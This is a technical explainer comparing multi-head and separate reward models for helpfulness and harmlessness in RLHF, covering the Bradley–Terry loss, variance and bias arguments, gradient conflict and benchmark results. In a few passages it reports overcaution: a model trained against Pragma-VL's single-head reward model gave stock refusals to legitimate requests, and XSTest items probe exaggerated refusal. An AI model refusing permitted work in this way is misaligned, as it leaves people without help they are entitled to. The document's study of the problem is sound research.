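# One reward model with several heads or a separate reward model for each attribute

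## How the two designs work

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, a single number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of chat models need it because human raters cannot judge every answer a language model produces during training. The raters judge a sample, the developers fit a reward model to those judgments, and the reward model then scores everything else. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

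People care about more than one quality in an answer. Working instructions for a bomb, for example, may help the person who asked for them, but they are not safe. Developers therefore often collect separate judgments on each attribute, most commonly helpfulness and harmlessness (which many papers call "safety"). They can then train one scoring network that the attributes share, with an output for each, or train a complete network for each attribute.

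### From comparisons to a score

For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote a prompt and then chose the better of two responses, which is the usual format for preference data. To build a reward model from such choices, developers start with an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a small layer that outputs one number. The new layer is called the head, and the rest of the transformer is the backbone.

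Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the backbone as a function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, which turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a vector of $d$ features. The head is a list $w$ of $d$ weights, and the score is the weighted sum of the features:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top f_\theta(x,y)$$

What links this number to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard form, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends on the two scores:

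$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of 2.20 means 90%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people actually made. For a dataset $D$ of prompts with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it is

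$$\ell(r; D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response scores 2.20 higher, the pair adds 0.11, and if the rejected response scores 2.20 higher, it adds 2.30. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to both doesn't change it, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. This doesn't matter when ranking answers to one prompt, but it makes it harder for a developer to set a cutoff below which an answer counts as unsafe.

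Developers use the finished score in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model produces $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to serve as new training material. In reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model's parameters move toward answers with higher scores, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

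$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version, KL measures how far apart their outputs are, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Both uses require a single number per answer, so a developer with several attribute scores needs a combination rule, such as a weighted sum, to turn them into one reward.

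### Three designs and their losses

The choice between shared and separate networks is easier to understand alongside a simpler design that has no attribute scores. Let $D_{\text{help}}$ be the comparisons from helpfulness raters and $D_{\text{harm}}$ those from harmlessness raters.

A mixed single-score model has one backbone and one head, and its developers pool the two datasets:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \ell\big(w^\top f_\theta;\; D_{\text{help}} \cup D_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

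A multi-head model also has one backbone, but each attribute has its own head:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w_{\text{help}},\,w_{\text{harm}}}\; \ell\big(w_{\text{help}}^\top f_\theta;\; D_{\text{help}}\big) + \ell\big(w_{\text{harm}}^\top f_\theta;\; D_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

The helpfulness comparisons change $w_{\text{help}}$ and the harmlessness comparisons change $w_{\text{harm}}$, while both sets of comparisons change $\theta$.

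Separate models split the backbone as well, so that the problem falls into two independent ones:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\,w_{\text{help}}}\; \ell\big(w_{\text{help}}^\top f_{\theta_1};\; D_{\text{help}}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\theta_2,\,w_{\text{harm}}}\; \ell\big(w_{\text{harm}}^\top f_{\theta_2};\; D_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

The two backbones commonly start as copies of the same pretrained model and then differ only through fine-tuning, but they can also start from different models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a safety model built on the 8-billion-parameter version, both trained with a pairwise loss or pairwise data. The losses can differ too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs and a safety model trained on single responses to a set of 106,000 prompts,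 with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Unlike pairs, these labels give the scale a meaningful zero.

A multi-head model can also combine different losses. Zhang and colleagues train one head on overall preference with the Bradley–Terry loss and another to predict numerical ratings of several attributes, using squared error as the loss. The two heads can learn from different prompts and responses. Llama 2's two reward models are the best-known example of full separation. Designs with small trainable add-ons for each attribute fall between the two approaches.

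Several published comparisons test the mixed single-score model against either multi-head or separate models, but do not compare those two designs with each other. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 single-head reward models, built on six small backbones, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. *ENCORE* (2025) compares a multi-head safety model with a single-head Bradley–Terry model on the same 8-billion-parameter backbone. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, also keeps the backbone fixed and varies the heads. Training against its single-head reward model produced a language model that gave stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests.

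Moving from the mixed model to separate models changes both the number of scores and the number of backbones, so a gain in accuracy could come from either. The experiment in *Pragma-VL* isolates the effect of the heads but does not test a second backbone. Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of separate backbones. They compare two heads on one backbone with a baseline that trains the preference model and the attribute-rating model separately, on backbones of the same type, and combines their outputs. But their comparison pairs overall preference with ratings of attributes such as coherence and verbosity, which is quite different from pairing helpfulness with harmlessness.

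### A pair on which the raters disagree

A small calculation shows why the number of scores is a separate question from the number of backbones. Suppose a risky request has two candidate responses, an answer and a refusal. 90% of helpfulness raters prefer the answer, and 90% of harmlessness raters prefer the refusal. The two attributes rank the same pair in opposite orders, which is called label conflict.

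Write $\Delta$ for the score of the answer minus the score of the refusal, and $p$ for the share of labels that favour the answer. The expected loss on this pair is

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from the two groups, then $p = \tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.1) = 0.5$ and the best $\Delta$ is 0. The mixed single-score model then gives the answer and the refusal the same score, although both groups of raters had strong preferences. Its loss is 0.69 per label, the same as for a coin flip, and a larger backbone or more data of the same kind will not lower it.

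With one score per attribute, $p$ is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. The best score differences are $+2.20$ and $-2.20$ (2.20 is the natural logarithm of 9), and the loss falls to about 0.33, the lowest value possible given the disagreement within each group. Separate models can reach these values, and so can two heads on a shared backbone, even though the labels conflict. If $\delta$ is the feature vector of the answer minus that of the refusal, the heads only have to satisfy $w_{\text{help}}^\top\delta = 2.20$ and $w_{\text{harm}}^\top\delta = -2.20$. For any nonzero $\delta$, some $w_{\text{help}}$ satisfies the first equation, and setting $w_{\text{harm}} = -w_{\text{help}}$ satisfies the second.

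The pooled result also depends on how much data each group supplied. Touvron and colleagues count 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's public preference data. If labels on the risky pair arrived in that proportion, $p$ would be about 0.69 and the mixed model would favour the answer by 0.79. The tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, which is a policy choice, would then depend on the relative sizes of the two datasets. With two scores, the developer makes that choice openly in the combination rule.

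Real datasets seldom contain such direct contradictions, because helpfulness raters and harmlessness raters mostly see different prompts. A mixed model instead has to learn a harder rule, which is to prefer the refusal when the request is dangerous and the answer otherwise. It can learn this rule if its features separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

The same condition applies to a shared backbone. Suppose its only useful feature is whether a response is a refusal. The difference $\delta$ is then identical for a dangerous request and an innocent one, so the harmlessness head cannot favour refusing the first and answering the second. It needs features that depend on both whether the response is a refusal and how dangerous the request is. A separate harmlessness model can use all its capacity for such features, whereas in a multi-head model the helpfulness loss also shapes what the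 backbone represents.

Opposite labels do not by themselves imply opposing updates to the backbone. At the start of training, when both score differences are near zero, the gradient of the helpfulness loss with respect to $\delta$ is $-0.4\,w_{\text{help}}$, and that of the harmlessness loss is $+0.4\,w_{\text{harm}}$. Their inner product is $-0.16\,w_{\text{help}}^\top w_{\text{harm}}$. If the heads point in similar directions, this product is negative and the two updates oppose each other, which is called gradient conflict. If the heads point in opposite directions, the product is positive and both updates push the features of the answer and the refusal further apart. Whether training on one attribute actually reduces accuracy on another, which is called interference, depends on the features and the course of training, and has to be measured.

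### What the benchmarks contain

Most of the measurements come from a few public benchmarks. In RewardBench, each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing scores 50%. The four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) contain 2,985 items. Sorting these items by what the right response is helps with the question of shared backbones.

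The right response is a refusal in 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety items, including 154 from XSTest, a test set that Röttger and colleagues designed to expose exaggerated caution. The remaining 250, also from XSTest, are innocent requests that contain alarming words and should be answered. A model that always preferred refusals would get two thirds of the safety items right, so the average can hide large differences between the two kinds of item. Lambert and colleagues found that Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, used as a reward model, was right on 80.5% of the XSTest items that call for refusal and 41.6% of those that call for an answer. UltraRM-13b was right on 66.2% and 94.8% respectively. Starling-RM-34B scored 97.4% and 93.6%, so a model that gives a single score can do well on both kinds of item when the prompts differ.

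The rest are ordinary pairs that differ in quality, such as correct code and code with a bug, or a response to the question and a fluent response to a slightly different question. Researchers usually count these as tests of helpfulness.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task than RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four. Guessing therefore yields 25%, so an accuracy of 40% is better than chance, though it would be worse than chance on RewardBench. Five of the six domains test some form of ordinary quality, such as factual accuracy or exact compliance with instructions. The sixth, safety, mainly tests refusal, since each of its 450 items has one noncompliant response and three compliant ones. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests both refusing and answering. Tanwar and Atanasova list 284 of its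 safety items as calling for refusal and 157 as calling for an answer. They describe RM-Bench as a choice among several responses, but Malik and colleagues do not class it that way, so its chance level needs checking before anyone draws strong conclusions from a score.

The benchmark's builders fixed one correct outcome for each of these safety items. The items do not record how helpfulness raters and harmlessness raters would each have ranked the same pair, so a high score does not show that a model has learned both rankings where they conflict. A multi-head model also needs a rule for combining its heads, or a choice of one head, before it can be scored, so *ENCORE* compares several weightings of the same heads.

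Accuracy is also an imperfect predictor of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between RewardBench scores and RLHF results. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.87 across 113 reward models) between benchmark score and downstream performance in best-of-$n$ sampling, which uses the reward model to pick the best of several samples. The link was weak in their 17 PPO runs, where reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Results dropped when the reward model and the language model came from different base models. A difference of a few points between a multi-head model and separate models is therefore better evidence about best-of-$n$ sampling than about reinforcement learning.

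## What theory predicts about sharing a backbone

A shared backbone learns from all the labels a developer has collected, while a separate model learns only from the labels for its own attribute. Estimates usually improve with more data, which is a statistical reason to expect multi-head models to be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues state this argument as a theorem. Its most important premise is that the same backbone parameters suit every attribute, and much of the theory of shared networks concerns what happens when they don't.

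### More labels, less variance

Zhang and colleagues assume that each attribute has a true score and that a label equals that score plus random noise. They also assume that some parameter vector $\theta^*$ makes the backbone right for every head. Training has to estimate $\theta^*$ from the labels.

The theorem relies on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a set of data determines an unknown quantity. In the simplest case, where someone measures one number $n$ times, each time with noise of variance $s^2$, the Fisher information is $n/s^2$, and the average of the measurements has variance $s^2/n$, the inverse.

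A network has many parameters, so its Fisher information is a matrix. Written as a total over the labeled responses $y_i$ and the heads $k$, it is

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \sum_{k}\sum_{i} \frac{v_{ki}\,v_{ki}^\top}{s_k^2}$$

Here $s_k^2$ is the noise variance of the labels for attribute $k$. The gradient $v_{ki}$ lists how much head $k$'s score for response $y_i$ would change with a small change in each parameter. A label is informative about a parameter if the score depends strongly on that parameter and the label has little noise.

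Every term in the sum is positive semidefinite, which means that it can add information in some direction of parameter space but can't remove any. A second head with its own labels therefore leaves the matrix the same or larger:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{shared}} = \mathcal{I}_{\text{alone}} + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \succeq 0$$

By the Cramér–Rao bound, the covariance of any unbiased estimate of the parameters is at least the inverse of the information matrix. Maximum-likelihood estimates approach this bound as the data grow, so more information means parameters that vary less from one training set to the next. The expected squared error of a score, measured against a fresh label, then splits into three parts:

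$$\text{MSE} \approx \text{bias}^2 + \nabla_\theta r(y)^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\, \nabla_\theta r(y) + s_k^2$$

Zhang and colleagues take the bias to be about zero. The label noise is the same however the developer trains the model, so only the middle term differs between the designs, and it is smaller for the shared backbone. They conclude that the preference head and the attribute head both have lower error with a shared backbone than with separate ones.

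A lemma in the same paper bounds the error in predicted preferences using the mean squared error (MSE) between predicted and true scores. The Bradley–Terry function $\sigma(z)$ has a slope of at most ¼, so an error in the score difference causes an error at most a quarter as large in the predicted preference probability. On average, that probability is off by at most $\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$. An MSE of 0.08 limits the average error to 10 percentage points, and an MSE of 0.02 limits it to 5.

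*Pragma-VL* extends the argument to three designs. The first has a single head. The sequential design trains attribute heads and then a small network that turns their outputs into an overall score. The parallel design trains the attribute heads and an overall head together. According to the theorem, the parallel design has the lowest error. Its advantage over the single head comes from the added information. It also has an advantage over the sequential design because the second stage of sequential training minimizes only the loss on the overall score, so the result is generally not the maximum-likelihood estimate for all the labels. Since all three designs have one backbone, this theorem doesn't rank a multi-head model against separate models. *Pragma-VL* relies on Zhang and colleagues for that comparison. Both papers report accuracy gains from joint training, but the gains don't show that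 the proofs are sound.

### Weak points in the proofs

Both papers claim strictly lower error for the shared backbone. Their proofs require $\Delta$ to be positive definite, meaning the second head adds some information in every direction of parameter space. Zhang and colleagues argue for this from a positive correlation between the attributes. If the gradients of two heads tend to point the same way, the second head adds information along the gradient of the first, but not necessarily in other directions. For example, if a backbone has two parameters and both heads have the gradient $(1, 0)$ on every response, the gradients are perfectly aligned, but the labels provide no information about the second parameter, however many the developer adds.

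In a large network, the information matrix is normally singular. It has no inverse, so the Cramér–Rao bound does not apply in the form that the two papers use. Each label for one head adds information along a single direction in parameter space. Zhang and colleagues took their human attribute ratings from a dataset of about 20,000 responses. Even with ten attributes per response, the ratings would cover at most 200,000 directions, while the smaller of their main backbones has about two billion parameters. More data would not fully solve the problem, because some changes to the parameters have no effect on the output. In a standard transformer, only the product of queries and keys enters the attention calculation, so doubling the weights that produce a layer's queries and halving those that produce its keys leaves every output unchanged, and no label can distinguish the two settings.

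A weaker version of the theorem still holds, with a guarantee of no higher error instead of lower error. If the labels for one attribute already determine a score, adding labels for another attribute can't raise the variance of that score, but may not lower it. This still requires one parameter vector to be right for every head.

The sign of the correlation also matters less than the papers suggest. *Pragma-VL* wrongly infers a positive correlation from its overall score being a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If the weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, a pair its annotators could choose, and the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, then the inner product of the overall gradient with the helpfulness gradient is $0.3 - 0.35 = -0.05$. But the information that one head adds along another's gradient depends on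 the square of their inner product, so a negative value counts as much as a positive one of the same size. Harmlessness labels that reliably reverse the helpfulness ranking are as informative about the shared features as labels that agree with it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to separate two attributes merely because their labels conflict.

The formula for the information matrix may overstate the gain, because it sums the heads' contributions as if their label noise were independent. Zhang and colleagues' own setup has correlated noise, which is plausible when one rater scores a response on several attributes at once. If two heads have identical gradients, equal noise variances and a noise correlation of 0.5, the second head raises the information by a third instead of doubling it. The formula is also for squared-error training, whereas the preference head uses the Bradley–Terry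 loss. That loss has its own information matrix, which also grows as labels accumulate, so the general argument still applies, but the amounts differ.

The lemma about preferences guarantees that a small squared error means a small preference error, but a design with a larger squared error can still predict preferences better. A model whose scores are all exactly 1 too high has an MSE of 1 and predicts every preference probability correctly, because the constant cancels. A model with independent random errors of ±0.5 has an MSE of 0.25 and gets some of the probabilities wrong. *Pragma-VL* nevertheless uses the lemma to rank its three designs by preference error.

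Zhang and colleagues prove another result, about the scores of the two heads instead of their errors. If the attribute ratings, taken together, rise with overall preference, then the average attribute score $r_m$ satisfies

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $r_s$ is the preference score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. They use this to explain why the preference head alone worked about as well in training as the average of both heads. For helpfulness and harmlessness the bound offers little protection, because a fall in one attribute can hide behind a rise in another. It can also be very loose. The constant $\varepsilon$ contains the factor $B/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $B$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $\lambda$ is the mean square of the feature differences in the direction where they vary least. If $B$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.0001, this factor is 1,000.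 Moreover, the proof considers only the best linear heads for a given set of features. It would hold equally for a backbone that a developer had trained on preferences alone and fitted with an attribute head afterwards, so it doesn't establish a benefit from joint training.

### When two attributes need different parameters

The zero-bias premise is harder to repair. Suppose that helpfulness needs a certain shared parameter to equal $a$, and harmlessness needs it to equal $b$. The developer has $n$ labels for each attribute, and each label is a noisy measurement of the value its attribute needs, with noise variance $s^2$. Two separate models each average their own labels. A shared parameter settles at the average of all $2n$ labels, which has half the variance but centers on $(a+b)/2$, wrong for both attributes by half the gap. The expected squared errors for each attribute are

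$$\text{separate: } \frac{s^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } \frac{s^2}{2n} + \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

Sharing a backbone gives a lower error only if $(a-b)^2 < 2s^2/n$. For $s = 1$, the table shows the largest gap $|a-b|$ at which sharing still helps, and the errors of the two designs when the gap is 0.1.

| Labels per attribute | Largest gap at which sharing helps | Separate error, gap 0.1 | Shared error, gap 0.1 |
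|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 0.00255 |

More labels reduce the variance but not the bias. With a gap of 0.1, separate models become more accurate than the shared one beyond 200 labels per attribute. At 10,000 labels per attribute, the shared estimate has about 25 times the error of the separate ones.

If the attributes have different amounts of data, $n_1$ and $n_2$, sharing helps both when $(a-b)^2 < s^2(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$ and harms both when the inequality is reversed. The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between two separate estimates, so sharing helps when the gap $|a-b|$ is smaller than the typical error in measuring it.

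The harm falls mostly on the attribute with less data. In Anthropic's preference data, which contain about 2.8 helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, the shared value would lie only 26% of the way from $a$ to $b$. The squared bias would be nearly eight times as large for harmlessness as for helpfulness. A developer could even this out by giving the harmlessness loss more weight, but this would increase the bias for helpfulness.

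These thresholds suggest that sharing should help most when an attribute has few labels and needs nearly the same features as the others, and that separate models should catch up as the data grow. The thresholds don't translate directly into numbers of preference labels for a real reward model, which has billions of parameters and no known $a$ or $b$. Unlike a single number, a network can also compute one feature that suits helpfulness and another that suits harmlessness, and each head can use the one it needs.

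### How much room the backbone has

Whether a shared backbone can support heads that rank responses differently depends on its capacity. With a single feature, two heads can only multiply the same number by different weights. Unless one of the weights is zero, the harmlessness head must rank every pair of responses exactly as the helpfulness head does, or reverse every ranking. The two heads can't give the same ranking for a cooking question and opposite rankings for a request for bomb instructions. With two features, each head can use a different one.

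Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, worked this out for linear regression. They consider $k$ tasks, where task $i$ has inputs $X_i$ and labels $y_i$. A shared matrix $B$ turns each input into $r$ features, and a separate head $A_i$ turns the features into the prediction for task $i$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\| X_i B A_i - y_i \big\|^2$$

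Let $\theta_i$ be the best coefficients for task $i$ when trained alone. If the number of features $r$ is at least the number of tasks $k$, the joint model can achieve $B A_i = \theta_i$ for every task by storing each $\theta_i$ in its own column of $B$ and having each head select its task's column. It then makes the same predictions as $k$ separate models, so the tasks neither interfere with one another nor gain from one another's data. Wu and colleagues conclude that the shared module's width must be limited to force information to pass between tasks, but that too tight a limit makes the tasks harm one another.

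They then studied the tightest limit, a single shared feature, to see when one task helps another. This depends on the tasks' inputs as well as on how similar their coefficients are. In a simulation, two candidate helper tasks had the same coefficients, with a cosine of about 0.96 to those of the target task. The helper whose inputs varied in the same directions as the target's improved the target's accuracy. The other helper's inputs varied mostly in different directions, and it harmed the target when that helper had few samples but helped once it had many. Helpfulness and harmlessness could likewise need similar features and still interfere, because their datasets contain mostly different prompts.

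Wu and colleagues also bound the error that remains when the helper task has plenty of data. The target's coefficients are then off, in relative terms, by at most

$$6c + \frac{1}{1-3c}\cdot\frac{\|\varepsilon_2\|}{\|X_2\theta_2\|}, \qquad c = \kappa(X_2)\,\sin(\theta_1,\theta_2) \le \tfrac13$$

Here task 1 is the helper, task 2 is the target, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the noise in the target's labels. The condition number $\kappa(X_2)$ measures how unevenly the target's inputs spread over different directions, and it is 1 when the spread is perfectly even. If the sine of the angle between the tasks is 0.01, the first term is 0.06 when the condition number is 1 and 0.6 when it is 10. More data for the helper task don't reduce this term below $6c$, so it plays a similar role to the bias in the example with $a$ and $b$.

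An experiment with real text supported the idea that width matters. Wu and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, on six sentence-classification tasks. They tried shared widths from 5 to 500 and found that 100 worked best, whereas the best single-task models had a combined width of 1,205. Average accuracy was 85.1% for the shared network and 82.6% for the separate ones. Sharing improved accuracy on the four closely related tasks, which all involved judging whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. Despite the higher average, accuracy fell on the two less related tasks, from 91.5% to 89.5% for telling subjective sentences from objective ones and from 85.7% to 78.7% for classifying types of question.

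Modern reward models are far from this regime. Their backbones produce feature vectors with thousands of entries but usually feed only a handful of heads, so the last layer has ample room for each head to use its own features. Read literally, the result for linear models would predict neither interference nor benefit. Wu and colleagues note that their advice to limit width contrasts with theoretical work on networks that have many more parameters than they need.

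Sharing can still matter in a wide network. One reason is that training may not find a solution without transfer, even though the linear result shows that one exists. When there are too few data to determine the parameters, many settings fit the labels equally well, and the labels for one attribute can influence which setting training reaches for another, for better or worse.

The other reason is that the earlier attention and feed-forward layers, which have to compute a feature such as "this request is dangerous", also serve the helpfulness head. A wide final vector has room for the feature, but the earlier layers may not learn to compute it while they adapt to another attribute.

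### How often gradients conflict

Competition between attributes in the shared layers should be visible as gradient conflict. Let $g_{\text{help}}$ and $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the backbone's parameters. When $g_{\text{help}} \cdot g_{\text{harm}} < 0$, a small step that lowers one loss by itself would raise the other. Joint training steps along the sum of the two, however, and a step of size $\eta$ changes the helpfulness loss by approximately

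$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_{\text{help}}\|^2 + g_{\text{help}} \cdot g_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

The helpfulness loss rises only if the conflict outweighs the first term. With a cosine of −0.1 between the gradients, the harmlessness gradient would have to be more than ten times as long as the helpfulness gradient. If the gradients have equal length, a small step raises neither loss. Mild conflict therefore slows learning without reversing it, and a count of negative inner products is not very informative without their sizes.

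Researchers disagree about how common conflict is in language models. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found it to be rare. Li and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six domains, and compared gradients across sources. The cosine similarity between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and between English domains it was mostly positive. Related languages such as English and German had especially similar gradients. Li and colleagues describe conflict as common in computer vision and in small language models, and argue that developers of large language models should exploit the agreement between tasks instead of guarding against conflict.

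Their formal definition is also stricter than the one above. They call a task conflicted when its gradient opposes the total gradient of all tasks, which is when a joint step would raise its loss. But they report cosines between pairs of tasks, so the definition doesn't explain their result.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found frequent conflict in a larger model. They used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics and general chat together, rewarding correct answers in mathematics and using a reward model to score chat. Gradients from the two domains often had a negative inner product, and their lengths differed too. In related experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B, models trained on a mixture did worse in each domain than a specialist. Even a model trained on 90% mathematics did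 worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics.

One likely cause is that mathematics and chat call for different behavior. Cai and colleagues observed that training on mathematics usually made Qwen's outputs less varied, while training on chat made them more varied. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients by projection improved average results, which suggests that the conflict caused some of the harm.

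The training objective may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues' models predicted the next token in every language and domain, so their tasks differed only in the text, whereas the tasks in Cai and colleagues' experiments had different goals. Model size can't explain the disagreement, since the larger model had more conflict. The way conflict was measured may also matter. Cai and colleagues found that conflict varied a great deal across parts of the transformer. The inner product for a whole model is the sum over its parts, so agreement elsewhere can hide strong conflict in a few layers.

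When joint training converges, the two gradients sum to zero. Either both are zero, which means that one parameter vector suits both attributes, or they are equal and opposite, with a cosine of −1. The second case occurs in the example with $a$ and $b$, where the shared parameter settles at the midpoint and each attribute pulls it toward its own value. Conflict early in training may only slow learning for a while, but conflict that persists and grows toward the end is a sign of bias that more data won't remove.

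Neither study trained reward models, and helpfulness and harmlessness heads share features of both settings. They can have the same Bradley–Terry loss, but their labels may rank a pair in opposite orders. In the earlier calculation for such a pair, the gradients conflict if the two heads point in similar directions and agree if they point in opposite ones. New heads usually start with random weights, and two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so there should be little conflict at first. Training on pairs that both kinds of rater rank the same way then makes the heads point in more similar directions. After that, a risky request with opposite labels produces conflict until the backbone has learned a feature for danger that the two heads can use differently. If this account is right, gradient conflict in reward models should be concentrated on risky requests,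 and averaging the gradient cosine over a dataset of mostly ordinary prompts could miss it.

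## Experiments in which joint training raised accuracy

According to the variance argument, a shared backbone should make each head more accurate, and joint training did raise accuracy in several experiments. In most of them, though, the joint model differed from the comparison models in more than the backbone. It often trained on more labels or used a better method to combine several scores into one.

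### A preference head and an attribute head

Zhang and colleagues call their two-headed design SMORM, short for joint single and multi-objective reward model. At the larger of two scales, they trained the preference head on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of pairwise choices, and the attribute head on UltraFeedback, which contains ratings by GPT models for 240,000 responses. At the smaller scale, they used 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2, in which people rated about 20,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The backbones were Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B.

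Zhang and colleagues compared the jointly trained model with a preference model trained only on the comparisons and an attribute model trained only on the ratings. They averaged the attribute head's outputs to get a single score. The table shows the accuracy of each head when trained alone and jointly.

| Backbone | Comparisons / rated responses | Preference head, RewardBench | Attribute head, RewardBench | Attribute head, RM-Bench |
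|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 400,000 / 240,000 | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 40,000 / 20,000 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 400,000 / 240,000 | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 40,000 / 20,000 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |

Joint training raised every average score. The attribute head on Mistral-7B with only the smaller data set gained the most, rising 13.9 points on RewardBench and 12.4 on RM-Bench. Nearly all of its RewardBench gain came from chat (71.8 to 94.4) and safety (54.3 to 83.6), while hard chat and reasoning rose by 1.7 points each.

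Accuracy fell in some individual sections. With the larger data set, the attribute head's accuracy on hard chat fell from 65.1 to 61.0 on Mistral-7B and from 50.0 to 48.3 on Gemma-2B. Joint training raised the preference scores, which were weak in this section, from 52.4 to 55.3 and from 38.0 to 45.5, so the two heads' scores moved closer together. On safety, the attribute head on Mistral-7B rose from 68.6 to 86.4, but the separate preference model already scored 86.7, and the joint preference head slipped to 85.9. At the smaller scale, both joint heads did better on safety than either separate model, scoring 80.5 and 83.6 against 64.9 and 54.3.

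If sharing works by reducing variance, it should help most when labels are scarce. Three of the four heads in the table gained more from joint training at the smaller scale, all except the attribute head on Gemma-2B. But the two scales also differ in who rated the responses, so this only weakly supports the theory.

Much of the preference head's gain may come from giving the backbone a second task, which may stop it from fitting the preference data too closely. GRM, a rival method, keeps a single reward head but also trains the backbone to generate text. Without any attribute ratings, the best version of GRM achieved at least 70% of SMORM's gain in each of the four settings. With Mistral-7B and the larger data set, it scored 79.5 and SMORM scored 79.8. Differences in training could also account for part of SMORM's lead, because Zhang and colleagues took the scores for GRM and the preference-only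 models from the paper that introduced GRM. When they trained GRM themselves, its scores varied between about 45 and 65 as they changed the weight of the text-generation loss, and stayed below the preference-only model's score.

SMORM was less sensitive to the weighting of its losses. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the attribute loss by 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. At 0.01 the attribute head did slightly worse than a separate attribute model, and at 10 the preference head did slightly worse than a separate preference model. At 0.1 and 1, both heads did better than the corresponding separate models.

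### Extra data or a shared backbone

The joint model was trained on both data sets, while each separate model was trained on only one. In the setting with the largest gain, the joint backbone was trained on 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated responses, while the separate attribute model was trained only on the ratings. The gain may therefore come from the additional data rather than from sharing a backbone.

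In the theorem, sharing helps by providing additional labels, so a developer who owns both data sets might not see this as a flaw. But the developer could also use both data sets without permanently sharing a backbone, by fine-tuning one model on the comparisons, copying it, and then fine-tuning the copy on the ratings. The attribute model would benefit from all the data and still have its own backbone. The main comparison doesn't include such a model, so it can't show whether the attributes need to share a network throughout training.

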